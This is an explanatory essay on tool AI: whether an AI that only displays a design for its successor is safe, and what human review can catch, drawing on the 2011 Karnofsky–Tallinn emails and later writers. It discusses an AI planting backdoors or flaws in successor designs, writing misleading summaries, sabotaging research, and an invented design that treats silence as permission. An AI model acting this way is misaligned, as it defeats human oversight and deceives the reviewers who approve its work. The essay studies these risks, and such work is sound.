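# Can a tool AI safely describe a better version of itself, and what can human review of the design catch?

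## Tool AI, successor designs and the people who check them

An engineer asks an AI system how to build a better version of itself. The system can only display text and figures on a screen; it cannot run programs, send messages or spend money. It answers with a design, perhaps forty pages with code attached, and nothing further happens until somebody decides to build it.

AI safety researchers use the term "tool AI" for an AI that works out answers or plans and displays them, leaving every action to people, whereas an agent carries out the actions it selects. The attraction of a tool AI is that if its answer would lead to a dangerous successor, meaning a new or changed AI system built from that answer, people can refuse to build it. How much this protects them depends on whether they can recognise the danger by reading the answer, and on what other checks they have when they cannot. Mathematicians,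 software engineers and AI researchers have gathered evidence on this, most of them without tool AI in mind.

### Tools, agents and oracles

The contrast between tool AI and agent AI took its standard form in 2012, in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity devoted to the risks of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that it had ignored tool AI, an idea he had discussed in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters.

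Karnofsky describes tool and agent AIs as programs with two steps. Both first use a set of data D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that scored well. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one to a driver, who can change the settings or ignore it. The same software can often run as either a tool or an agent. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, acted as an agent on television, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

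In the engineer's case, P might be the successor's score on a set of tests, D everything the system has stored about machine learning, and A the building of one particular design. A tool prints the design, whereas an agent starts the training run. All the hard calculation happens in the first step, which they share, so a tool can arrive at exactly the design that an agent would have built. The tool's advantage is that it gives people a summary and time to use it before anything happens.

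The term oracle AI causes more confusion. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. By that definition, the engineer's system is both an oracle and a tool. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish the two. The oracles he had read about were either hostile systems "trapped in a box" or systems carefully built to want to be helpful, whereas his tool has no wants. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Tools versus agents*, one reader took a tool to be an oracle that people ask for plans. Another thought that an oracle cares about something beyond the question it is answering, and so has a motive to influence other things, while a tool only reports which plans score highest. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising,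 argues that every oracle is agent-like, because a system that reaches a correct belief must have selected it from a great many incorrect ones, and that kind of selection is already the pursuit of a goal.

This dispute over words affects what a reviewer has to look for. If she is sure that the system has no goals, she can look only for errors, but otherwise she also has to look for deliberate traps.

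### What the answer may contain

"Design" is a loose word for what the engineer receives. How much of it she can read depends heavily on the form it takes.

The simplest form is a prose description, such as "make the network larger, filter the training data in this way, add a memory". A reviewer can read every word and follow the reasoning, but prose leaves most decisions open, and a person or an AI has to settle them after the review is over. AI systems already offer design ideas in something close to this form. For a report of November 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's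 coding assistant. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex had suggested a change.

Source code is more exact, and a patient programmer can trace what each instruction does. This is difficult when a program is long and distant parts of it affect each other. Several of the self-improving systems in Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement (the process in which each version of an AI helps to make the next), produce changes to source code. They rewrite the harness, the ordinary program that gives a model its tools, memory and working routine, and leave the model itself alone. A person can read a harness from end to end, but in some places the program sends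 the model a question and acts on the reply, and the harness code doesn't determine what that reply will be.

An engineer can learn from a modern model's training program how the model acquired its behaviour, but very little about what that behaviour is. Developers write a fairly short program that sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. For a language model, the program feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict what comes next, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It does this repeatedly across an enormous body of text. What the finished model can do and how it responds to a question depend on the final weights, so developers who run the same program on different text get a different model.

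A design can also take the form of a training recipe with its data. The recipe sets out the structure of the network, what training should reward, and the order of the stages. An expert can read the recipe in an afternoon and object to, say, a reward for keeping users talking as long as possible. She cannot read all the data, which for a large language model runs to trillions of words. She can sample it and search it for known problems, but a harmless-looking sample does not show how the whole dataset will affect a model. Some of the data may also come from an AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) lists generated training data, program revision and automated experiments among the parts of self-improvement that current models have made practical.

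Finally, the answer may consist of trained weights, ready to run, in a very long file of numbers. Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. A person reading one number a second would need more than 850 years to get through that many, and would understand the model no better at the end, since a single weight seldom means anything by itself. People can run the model and watch what it does, or use software to look for patterns among the weights, but they can't read the weights the way a programmer reads code.

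Much of Karnofsky's case depends on the tool displaying its conclusions transparently. Armstrong's readers were already arguing about whether such transparency was realistic. One cited spam filters, whose method people understand even where the individual numbers are opaque. Another replied that almost every other learning method then in use was harder to understand than the simplest spam filter. Large neural networks have made the second point much stronger.

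A design will often combine a few pages of explanation, some code, a recipe and a pointer to a dataset. A team that studies only the explanation, which is the easiest part to read, leaves the code, recipe and dataset unreviewed.

### Why a design may be bad

The AI may simply have made a mistake, such as misremembering a result, introducing a bug or misreading the question. Karnofsky acknowledges that a tool can misinterpret a question and so rank the wrong option first. Mistakes are common in AI-assisted research in 2026. OpenAI found that work its agents had apparently finished could contain errors that took people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Such errors can be hard to find even though nobody has hidden them.

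A design can also be a correct answer to the wrong problem. If the engineer set P as the score on a collection of tests, the highest-scoring design may be for a successor that does very well on those tests and worse at the work they were supposed to represent. Checking the calculation will not reveal this, because the calculation is right. A reviewer has to question the criterion itself. In Armstrong's more extreme example, the wrong criterion corrupts the summary that reviewers rely on to catch such problems. The tool must write summaries that people in the future would agree were good. A plan to lobotomise everybody, summarised as a plan to cure everybody, might then rank highest, because the people left at the end would not object.

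The last possibility is that the system has a goal its users do not want. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect this of a tool. Armstrong is less sure. He suggests that it may be impossible to produce a superintelligent AI without giving it goals at some stage of its development, and that if developers fail to remove every fragment of those goals, the supposed tool is an agent that uses people to carry out its plans. Such a system might deliberately put a flaw in the design. A backdoor would be an especially awkward flaw because it stays inactive until a particular input or condition appears.

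A reviewer often cannot tell from a design whether a flaw is an oversight, a by-product of optimising for speed, or deliberate. For example, a design might let the successor change its own instructions without asking anyone. The reviewer would fix this the same way in each case, but the cause affects how many more flaws she should expect, and where. Honest mistakes occur regardless of who will read the work, whereas an author who plants a flaw can put it where reviewers seldom look. A review's miss rate, the share of the flaws present that it fails to find, may therefore be much higher for planted flaws than for ordinary bugs, so a rate measured on bugs is at best a rough guide to how much sabotage a review would miss.

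### Ways of checking it

Software engineers have two established ways of checking a program by reading it. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. In an inspection, which is more formal, several people with assigned roles read code or design documents according to a plan and record the defects they find.

Testing means running all or part of the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen. It can expose behaviour that no reader would have predicted. But it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a well-made backdoor responds only to an input that nobody is likely to try by accident.

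A model audit is a search for properties that a trained model's developers did not intend, made by questioning the model or examining its weights. It is the only one of these methods designed for the part of a modern AI that people cannot read. But an audit needs a trained model, so if the tool has supplied prose, code or a recipe, people have to train the successor before they can audit it. This makes the separation between displaying a plan and executing it less clean, because people must carry out part of the design before they can finish checking it.

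Karnofsky doubted that human review alone could make a very powerful agent safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked and accepted a supposed proof that the design was safe. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the result. He gave no calculation for the figure and said he had no tight argument for it. His reasoning about untested plans also applies to a tool AI when the successor it describes is a powerful agent.

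How far trial runs can fill the gap depends on what people want to know. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by Business Standard that proposed ideas can be validated in games, mathematics and coding, but that most real situations offer no such immediate signal. People can time a successor to see whether it runs faster than its predecessor. It is much harder to establish by experiment whether it would stay honest with a user it could profit from deceiving, and the successor's safety depends on properties of that sort.

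### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Few engineers now work with an assistant that only displays answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), people at the company used to copy short pieces of code out of a chatbot. Its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. In a survey by Anthropic, which sells such agents, 57% of organisations were using agents for multi-stage work. Yet when an engineer has to approve an agent's change to the code that will train the next model, she is in the same position as the user of a tool AI, deciding whether to accept part of a successor's design. She also has much more to read than before. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts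 University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* (2026) that engineers who cannot check the agents' work in time may turn into "rubber stamps".

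## Is an AI that only describes its successor safe? The arguments since 2011

The case for letting a tool AI describe its own successor rests on four premises:

1. What the AI produces is only information, which changes nothing by itself.
2. People decide whether to build what it describes.
3. People can tell a good design from a bad one.
4. Nobody will connect the AI's output to a program that builds each design automatically.

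Finding out whether people can judge a design largely requires experiments, and the writers who have argued about tool AI since 2011 had few to draw on. They wrote much more about the other three premises. Most of their arguments appear, at least in outline, in emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn.

### The emails of 2011

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the edited transcript of a phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part in the call. Karnofsky argued for an AI that reports instead of acting. Tallinn worried that a system working on a hard enough question might take over more hardware to finish the calculation, or might try out its answer on the world.

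Karnofsky replied by email that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. Programmers had taken a procedure they already understood and run it on faster hardware. He suggested that computers might overtake people at prediction in the same way, if people worked out how the brain turns data into predictions.

Tallinn replied with three scenarios for such a "limited oracle". It might be unable to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do, in which case it is not more capable than its makers. It might predict those effects better than its developers can and make the changes, which is the classic picture of runaway self-improvement. Or it might be able to work out improvements but, for some reason, not make them. This last case is the tool AI, and Tallinn thought it unstable because someone could write a trivial "master" program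 that asks the predictor for code improvements, installs them and asks again. The predictor would have no new goals, but the two programs together would form a system that rewrites itself. A different master program could keep asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky answered with a sketch of the program he had in mind, which the two men called the "Google Maps AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work.) With plainer names, his loop looks like this:

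```
scoring_rule = work_out_what_the_user_wants(request)
for each action in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = scoring_rule(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far, remember this action
report(the remembered action)
```

The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the loop runs. The report breaks the winning action into steps and shows what the program predicts at each step. The user can then add a constraint and run the loop again. No line of the program carries out an action, but Karnofsky still called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

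Karnofsky asked Tallinn which line of the program worried him, and Tallinn chose `predict`. They had defined the program as an AGI, so that function now contained every hard problem about AGI. Karnofsky did not see the danger. He reasoned that people can imagine the results of an action without performing it, so a computer using the same method should be able to as well.

Tallinn also asked whether the obvious way to strengthen the program was to ask it how to improve its own source code. Karnofsky said "Maybe". He thought a program might be intelligent enough to cure every disease and still be unable to find a change that it knew would improve its predictions in every field. He argued that evolution had refined the human method through millions of years of trial and error, which the program could not repeat. He also thought an owner in a hurry would ask for medicines or weapons first. Tallinn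 disagreed, writing that software teams are always looking for programming talent and that a team with a half-finished AI would put it to work on the project.

Karnofsky partly conceded this point. He would bet that developers would use a budding AI in any way that was clearly safe, such as "asking it for ways to improve itself and considering them". He thought they might also build specialised programs to run improvement loops on particular parts of the work. He did not expect them to give it open-ended authority to act in the world.

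By late June, Tallinn was arguing that Karnofsky would be right only if the first AGI was a tool, its predictions had no side effects, and nobody could use it to create another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky objected that anyone can restate a prediction as a long string of conditions. He also thought that by then they disagreed more about how people would use software than about how it works. That description was fair and still applies to much of the debate.

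In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky added the claim that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds, or at a chosen level of intelligence, and yield another tool. This is a good answer to people who say that self-improvement must end in an agent, since any programmer can write a loop that stops after ten rounds. But something has to install the changes between rounds. People can consider each change if they install it themselves, but if the process does it, the first version they see already contains ten changes nobody has read. In the emails, Karnofsky had sketched a loop that installs its own changes, for an unscrupulous owner. It modifies the predictor, works out a plan for taking over the world, and repeats until the plan is fast and reliable enough to display.

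### Running the loop on three designs

An invented example shows what the loop can select. The engineer asks for the successor that completes the most tasks in a test of 200. In 180 of them, the successor already has the access it needs. In the other 20, it must ask a person for permission to continue, but the test runs overnight and nobody answers. Designs A and B wait for a reply and run out of time. One line in design C's long configuration file makes it treat the lack of a reply as permission.

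| Design | Ordinary tasks completed (of 180) | Permission tasks completed (of 20) | Score (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 0 | 126 |
| B | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| C | 133 | 15 | 148 |

The loop predicts a score of 126 for A and stores it. B replaces A, C replaces B, and the tool reports C. C does worse than B on the ordinary tasks but scores higher overall because of the 15 tasks it finished without permission. Nobody asked for a successor that acts without permission, and the tool has no preference either way. The loop selected for acting without permission because it raised the score. If the engineer had counted those 15 tasks as failures, C would have scored 133 and B would have won.

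Karnofsky would have the engineer look at the proposal, add a constraint and run the loop again. That works if she notices the line that treats silence as consent. The scoring rule has no entry for permission, so it gives the tool no more reason to report this line than to report a file name. Further rounds make the problem harder to spot. If the next candidates are all variations on C, they will probably all include the line, so comparing their scores cannot show her what it contributes.

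Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful search may satisfy its criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, a real experiment, researchers searched for a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio receiver that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

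An online reading group discussed this part of the book in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*. One reader understood Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, so tools will resemble agents in the ways that cause trouble. Another replied that you can pause a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, and predict exactly what it will do next. This reader thought that only opaque searches, such as neural networks, could produce an agent by accident. An engineer today would consult a large neural network, so that exception covers most of the cases that matter. Bostrom thought that an openly agent-like design could be more predictable, because people could examine its values separately from its beliefs.

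### Whether the output is only information

Yudkowsky's argument that every oracle is agent-like goes back at least to *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). His response to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), focuses on how a tool AI would find its answers. No program can check every possible action, so a real one needs some method of deciding which to consider. Its answer then depends on which actions that method readily generates, as well as on the scoring rule. In the example above, the program can choose design C only if the method generates it.

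Yudkowsky mainly criticizes the last line, `report`. Explaining a plan to a user is harder than it sounds, because a programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another, and Yudkowsky thinks the obvious answers all go wrong. If the program aims at accurate beliefs, it may choose a prediction that comes true because someone heard it. One of his commenters imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. If the program aims at good results, it may tell the user something false that leads her to do the useful thing, and if it aims to make her happy, drugs would achieve that.

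Armstrong's example of a lobotomy plan summarised as a cure comes from the same difficulty. In *Tools versus agents*, he concludes that a tool's criteria for a good summary play the same role as an agent's goal. People cannot solve this by rating sample summaries from the tool, because they cannot rate a summary without knowing what it summarises. They could train the tool on toy problems, but good summaries of those would not guarantee a good summary of a plan that affects the whole species. At most, he allows for spot checks.

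I think much of this disagreement turns on what exactly the tool scores, and a little arithmetic makes the difference visible.

 

Suppose plan X would be worth 90 points if people carried it out, and plan Y would be worth 70. Readers would accept X half the time and Y nine times out of ten, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. A tool that scores the plans themselves ranks X first. A tool that scores the effect of showing each plan multiplies the plan's value by its chance of acceptance, which gives 45 for X and 63 for Y, so it ranks Y first. Making a plan look better than it is can raise only the second kind of score, because only that score depends on whether readers accept the plan.

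Karnofsky's loop scores plans by how large they would make P. One of Armstrong's readers defended it by saying that a tool only reports which plans would make P large and does not try to make it large. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the same distinction. He argues that a system can optimise advice for the results of following it without optimising it to persuade the client to accept it. His oracles would offer several options, each with projected costs, benefits and risks.

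Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a similar system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit probabilities throughout. It would be designed to explain the world, with no aim of changing it or pleasing anyone. They suggest using it to help scientists, to screen the actions that AI agents propose, and eventually to help people build more capable AI safely. The last of these uses is what the engineer asks for. The paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system.

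One of Armstrong's arguments still applies when the plans are scored. Plans take time, and people can stop them halfway. If a plan begins by killing one person after another, people will abandon it early, so a predictor that takes this into account gives it a low score. Armstrong counts this as a real difference between a tool and an agent. But the same calculation favours plans that people will not want to stop, or cannot. It also favours plans that make further use of the AI, because a superintelligent assistant is the most useful resource its owners have. He therefore expects proposals such as creating a new AI with particular motivations to rank near the top. Such a proposal would normally be a warning sign, but an engineer who has asked for a successor is expecting one.

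The systems people consult today are not as cleanly structured as Karnofsky's loop. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. Drexler allows that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". A model trained purely to predict can also produce agent-like output. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, says in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions) that the danger of harmful planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text but could imitate agents well. None of this shows that a predictor far more capable than people would slant the design of a successor, and nobody has had such a predictor to test.

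### Whether people go on deciding

Karnofsky expected AGI to run as a tool because he thought nearly all software makes suggestions and leaves the decision to people. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* replies that most software acts without human approval. For example, computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they see. Programmers include a human step when the person's advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't.

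Gwern quantifies the delay with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human oversight takes half the time of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double their speed. The same limit applies to AI design. If a design cycle takes ten days, five for the AI and five for the reviewers, an infinitely fast AI would still need five days per cycle. A competitor with an equally fast AI and one day of review would finish a cycle every day. Tallinn had already suggested in 2011 that rival owners would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but did not think it very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner to win outright.

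People may also become worse at deciding. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and chose among the programs' suggested moves. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. He expects people who trust a tool to check fewer of its answers before acting on them. He grants that law and the fear of rare disasters can hold back the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

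Drexler disagrees that human oversight must slow AI research. He distinguishes taking part in the research from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that people can do the latter from outside the central research loop without slowing it down. He also sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Even if both claims are right, the engineer's position would be weaker than it looks, because someone who monitors from outside the loop no longer reads each design and decides whether to build it. She sets the aims and watches for trouble, which is a different safeguard from the one in Karnofsky's emails. Anthropic's report that human code review has become a bottleneck suggests that the people who approve changes now face the pressure Gwern described, though they still make the decision.

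### Connecting the tool to a builder

In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in route advice.

Something similar soon happened in AI design. Gwern lists dozens of papers from 2016 onwards on using algorithms, often neural networks themselves, to design neural networks. In a typical set-up, one program proposes a network, a computer trains it and measures its performance, and the result guides the next proposal. This is Tallinn's master program attached to a very narrow predictor. More recent systems, such as those in Huxiu's survey, rewrite the harness around a model, and Anthropic's agents run the code they write. So of the four premises, the one that nobody would connect the output to a builder has held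 up worst. But the network searches did not set off the runaway process Tallinn feared, and they fit Karnofsky's forecast of specialised loops that improve particular parts of the work.

Speed is one reason for making the connection. Another, Gwern argues, is that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act like a tool whenever action would not help. Action often does help. For example, a tool has to judge from existing data which network will work best, while an agent can train a small version and see. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became better than any person by playing against itself. In 2011 Karnofsky had thought that superhuman programs came mostly from people finding the right algorithm, giving chess as his example.

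Karnofsky replies that a tool that lacks data can report what it needs and how to collect it, and people can let it collect more for itself as they gain confidence in each kind of request. This keeps people in charge but causes some delay. It also gives the tool autonomy gradually, through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. His answer to the worry about a race for power fits this history less well. He pictured a programmer who unleashes an agent out of shortsighted greed, against all conventional wisdom, and he recommended security measures to stop such people, but the researchers who automated network design were doing ordinary engineering.

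Drexler's report also describes AI helping to improve AI, but through many separate services with no self-modifying agent at the centre. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) concluded, reassuringly, that human researchers would still have to apply the AI's insights, and that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project". That conclusion now looks dated, since OpenAI reports that its agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take two to four hours.

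Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a connected system might stop improving itself of its own accord, because an AI able to build a more capable successor would face the same danger from it that people do. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a stronger one and gives it a copy of its own scoring rule. If the rule rewards each system for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Sharing a single rule would not solve the problem, because training can instil a goal that merely coincided with the reward. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

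Salib expects AIs to understand this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to reliably control the result. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

The paper is less reassuring for the engineer because a footnote excludes narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals and that people use to improve AI, which Salib calls a serious danger. Karnofsky's tool is much like these systems, since something without goals has nothing to fear from a successor. If the supposed tool does have goals, Salib's argument implies that it has a motive to spoil the design. He suggests that AIs trying to hold back progress could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or use illusory results to draw them into fruitless research. He reports no experiment in which an AI with lasting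 goals had to choose whether to help build its successor.

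## Is it easier to check a design than to make one?

The remaining premise is that people can tell a good design from a bad one. Those who accept it usually start from ordinary problems, where checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 could try each prime number in turn and would succeed on the twenty-fourth, 89, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. A simple program can also check a formal proof by confirming that every line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, however long the proof took to find. And if an AI claims that its version of a program runs twice as fast, an engineer can time both.

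In each case the checker has everything she needs. But the most important question about a successor design is how the finished system will behave, including in situations nobody has tested, and the design is only one cause of that behaviour.

### A faster multiplication and a new reward

Suppose the engineer's forty pages include two proposals. The first is a faster routine for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation. The second changes the reward function, the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

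For the routine, take the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. The ordinary way of multiplying two grids, each with two rows and two columns, needs eight multiplications of single numbers. Strassen's needs seven:

```
first grid:   a  b        second grid:   e  f
              c  d                       g  h

m1 = (a + d)(e + h)       m5 = (a + b)h
m2 = (c + d)e             m6 = (c - a)(e + f)
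m3 = a(f - h)             m7 = (b - d)(g + h)
m4 = d(g - e)

top left     = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
top right    = m3 + m5
bottom left  = m2 + m4
bottom right = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

The top right entry should equal af + bh. Adding m3 and m5 gives af − ah + ah + bh, and the middle terms cancel. After three more sums like this, the reviewer knows that the method works for all numbers, without knowing how Strassen found it. She still has to confirm that the code follows the formulas and does nothing else, and to check the rounding errors, because computers round numbers and the new order of operations changes the rounding. If she remains suspicious, she can have the program test each answer as it runs, by multiplying it by a random column of numbers and comparing the result with what the two original grids give for that column. For large grids this takes much less computation than a full multiplication,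 and it would probably catch even a planted flaw that affected only certain inputs.

The successor will write software, and its reward function currently gives it 1 point if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Users have complained about interruptions, so the AI proposes subtracting 0.1 for every question the model asks. Suppose one question always clears up an unclear request. Asking then earns 0.9, while guessing earns, on average, the probability that the guess is right. Guessing therefore earns more whenever the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The reviewer can work this out on paper. She might accept a risk of up to 10% that the model guesses the wrong colour for a button, but not that it guesses wrong about which customer database to delete.

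She cannot work out on paper what a model trained under the rule will learn. It might learn to ask only when it is in real doubt, to stop asking altogether, or to put its questions in code comments, which the penalty doesn't count. All three habits could score about equally well on the training tasks.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In the edited version published by MIRI, the current name of the institute that Karnofsky criticised, he argues, as Salib does, that training a system hard on a scoring rule does not make it pursue that rule. The researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, but he accepts this point in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He adds that, in a sufficiently capable AI, a very wide range of motivations would lead to good training scores.

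| | Faster multiplication | Penalty for questions |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer has to know | School algebra, the programming language, how much rounding error the network tolerates | What users ask for, when a question is worth the delay, how training turns rewards into habits |
| What she can measure at once | Correctness, speed, rounding error | How often the penalty would have applied in past sessions |
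| What shows only after training | Perhaps a slight effect of rounding on the model | Which questions the model stops asking, and what it does with unclear requests unlike those in training |

### The case that checking is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, relied heavily on the idea that checking is easier than making. He wanted AI to do most of the research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while people concentrated on judging the results. He noted that most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that solutions to a large class of formal problems are easy to check and hard to find. He saw the same pattern in daily life. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build.

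His most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had separate committees judge the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12. Yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, though they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Reviewers in psychology accepted many findings that other scientists built on for years before researchers tried and failed to reproduce them.

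Christiano goes further than Leike, writing that in practical research, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases this on experience and gives little argument for it. He also expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, so they needn't judge a design only by reading it. The engineer could train a small model with the penalty and see which questions disappear. But Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing forces a company to learn such lessons in time, since it can probably sell a valuable AI without having solved alignment.

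Leike lists exceptions to his principle, and several matter for successor designs. He points out that programmers can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer unaware of this trick could read malicious training code and miss the flaw. Code that may attack the computer it runs on is also hard to check, because people have to review it carefully before running it. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, and he cites a theorem on the limits of analysing programs in support.

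His simplest exception is a handwritten signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate. When Leike used this example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that the reverse is true of a digital signature, which anybody can verify but is very hard to forge without the secret key. So the checker's advantage can depend on what the maker has to supply with the work. The engineer could refuse any new routine without a formal proof, but it is much harder to say what the AI should supply with the penalty.

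Leike's rule is to discard any AI-produced research that people cannot rigorously evaluate. Under that rule, the engineer could keep the multiplication routine but might have to discard the penalty, even if it would have worked well.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's proposals, objected that choosing the plans that look best to a reviewer also favours plans that fool her. This can happen even to a very good reviewer. In a hypothetical example, an AI writes 1,000 designs, of which 10 are sound. She approves 9 of the sound designs and 2% of the 990 unsound ones, which is about 20. Fewer than a third of the 29 designs she approves are sound, even though nobody has tried to deceive her. If developers then train the AI on her approvals, it will get better at producing whatever those 29 designs have in common, which may have little to do with soundness.

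By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he says he is more optimistic than ever but warns that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He hopes an AI about as good as people at alignment research will be enough, because experts could still follow its work. One reader replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The reader also thought nobody could pick out the doubtful judgements to check, because a model makes them throughout its work, even when deciding which results to plot.

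### What a reviewer does not know

Item 30 of *AGI Ruin* is about pivotal acts, by which Yudkowsky means acts powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people cannot perform such an act today, an AI that can plan it must know something they don't, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. If people can fully understand an AI's plans in advance, he thinks the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. In MIRI's version, he concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check first.

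People who can't find a plan may still be able to check it. Strassen's formulas were new to mathematicians in 1969, but any of them could verify the formulas with school algebra. Algebra is enough to check a formula, though, and Yudkowsky is talking about plans whose results depend on a world people only partly understand. He compares them to an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they don't know.

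They could build it, though, and feel the cold air, which would show them what the drawing could not. But they would not learn that way that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer. The penalty for questions is similar. Testers can soon count how many questions the new model asks, but the harm from a question it failed to ask may appear much later, for example when it deletes somebody's database.

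Item 30 also applies only to pivotal acts. A modest improvement to a coding assistant isn't one, so the argument leaves open whether people could check a long series of modest successors. Christiano rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. He expects AI to improve AI gradually, through research much like what humans do. A reviewer would then see many smaller changes, each closer to what she already understands.

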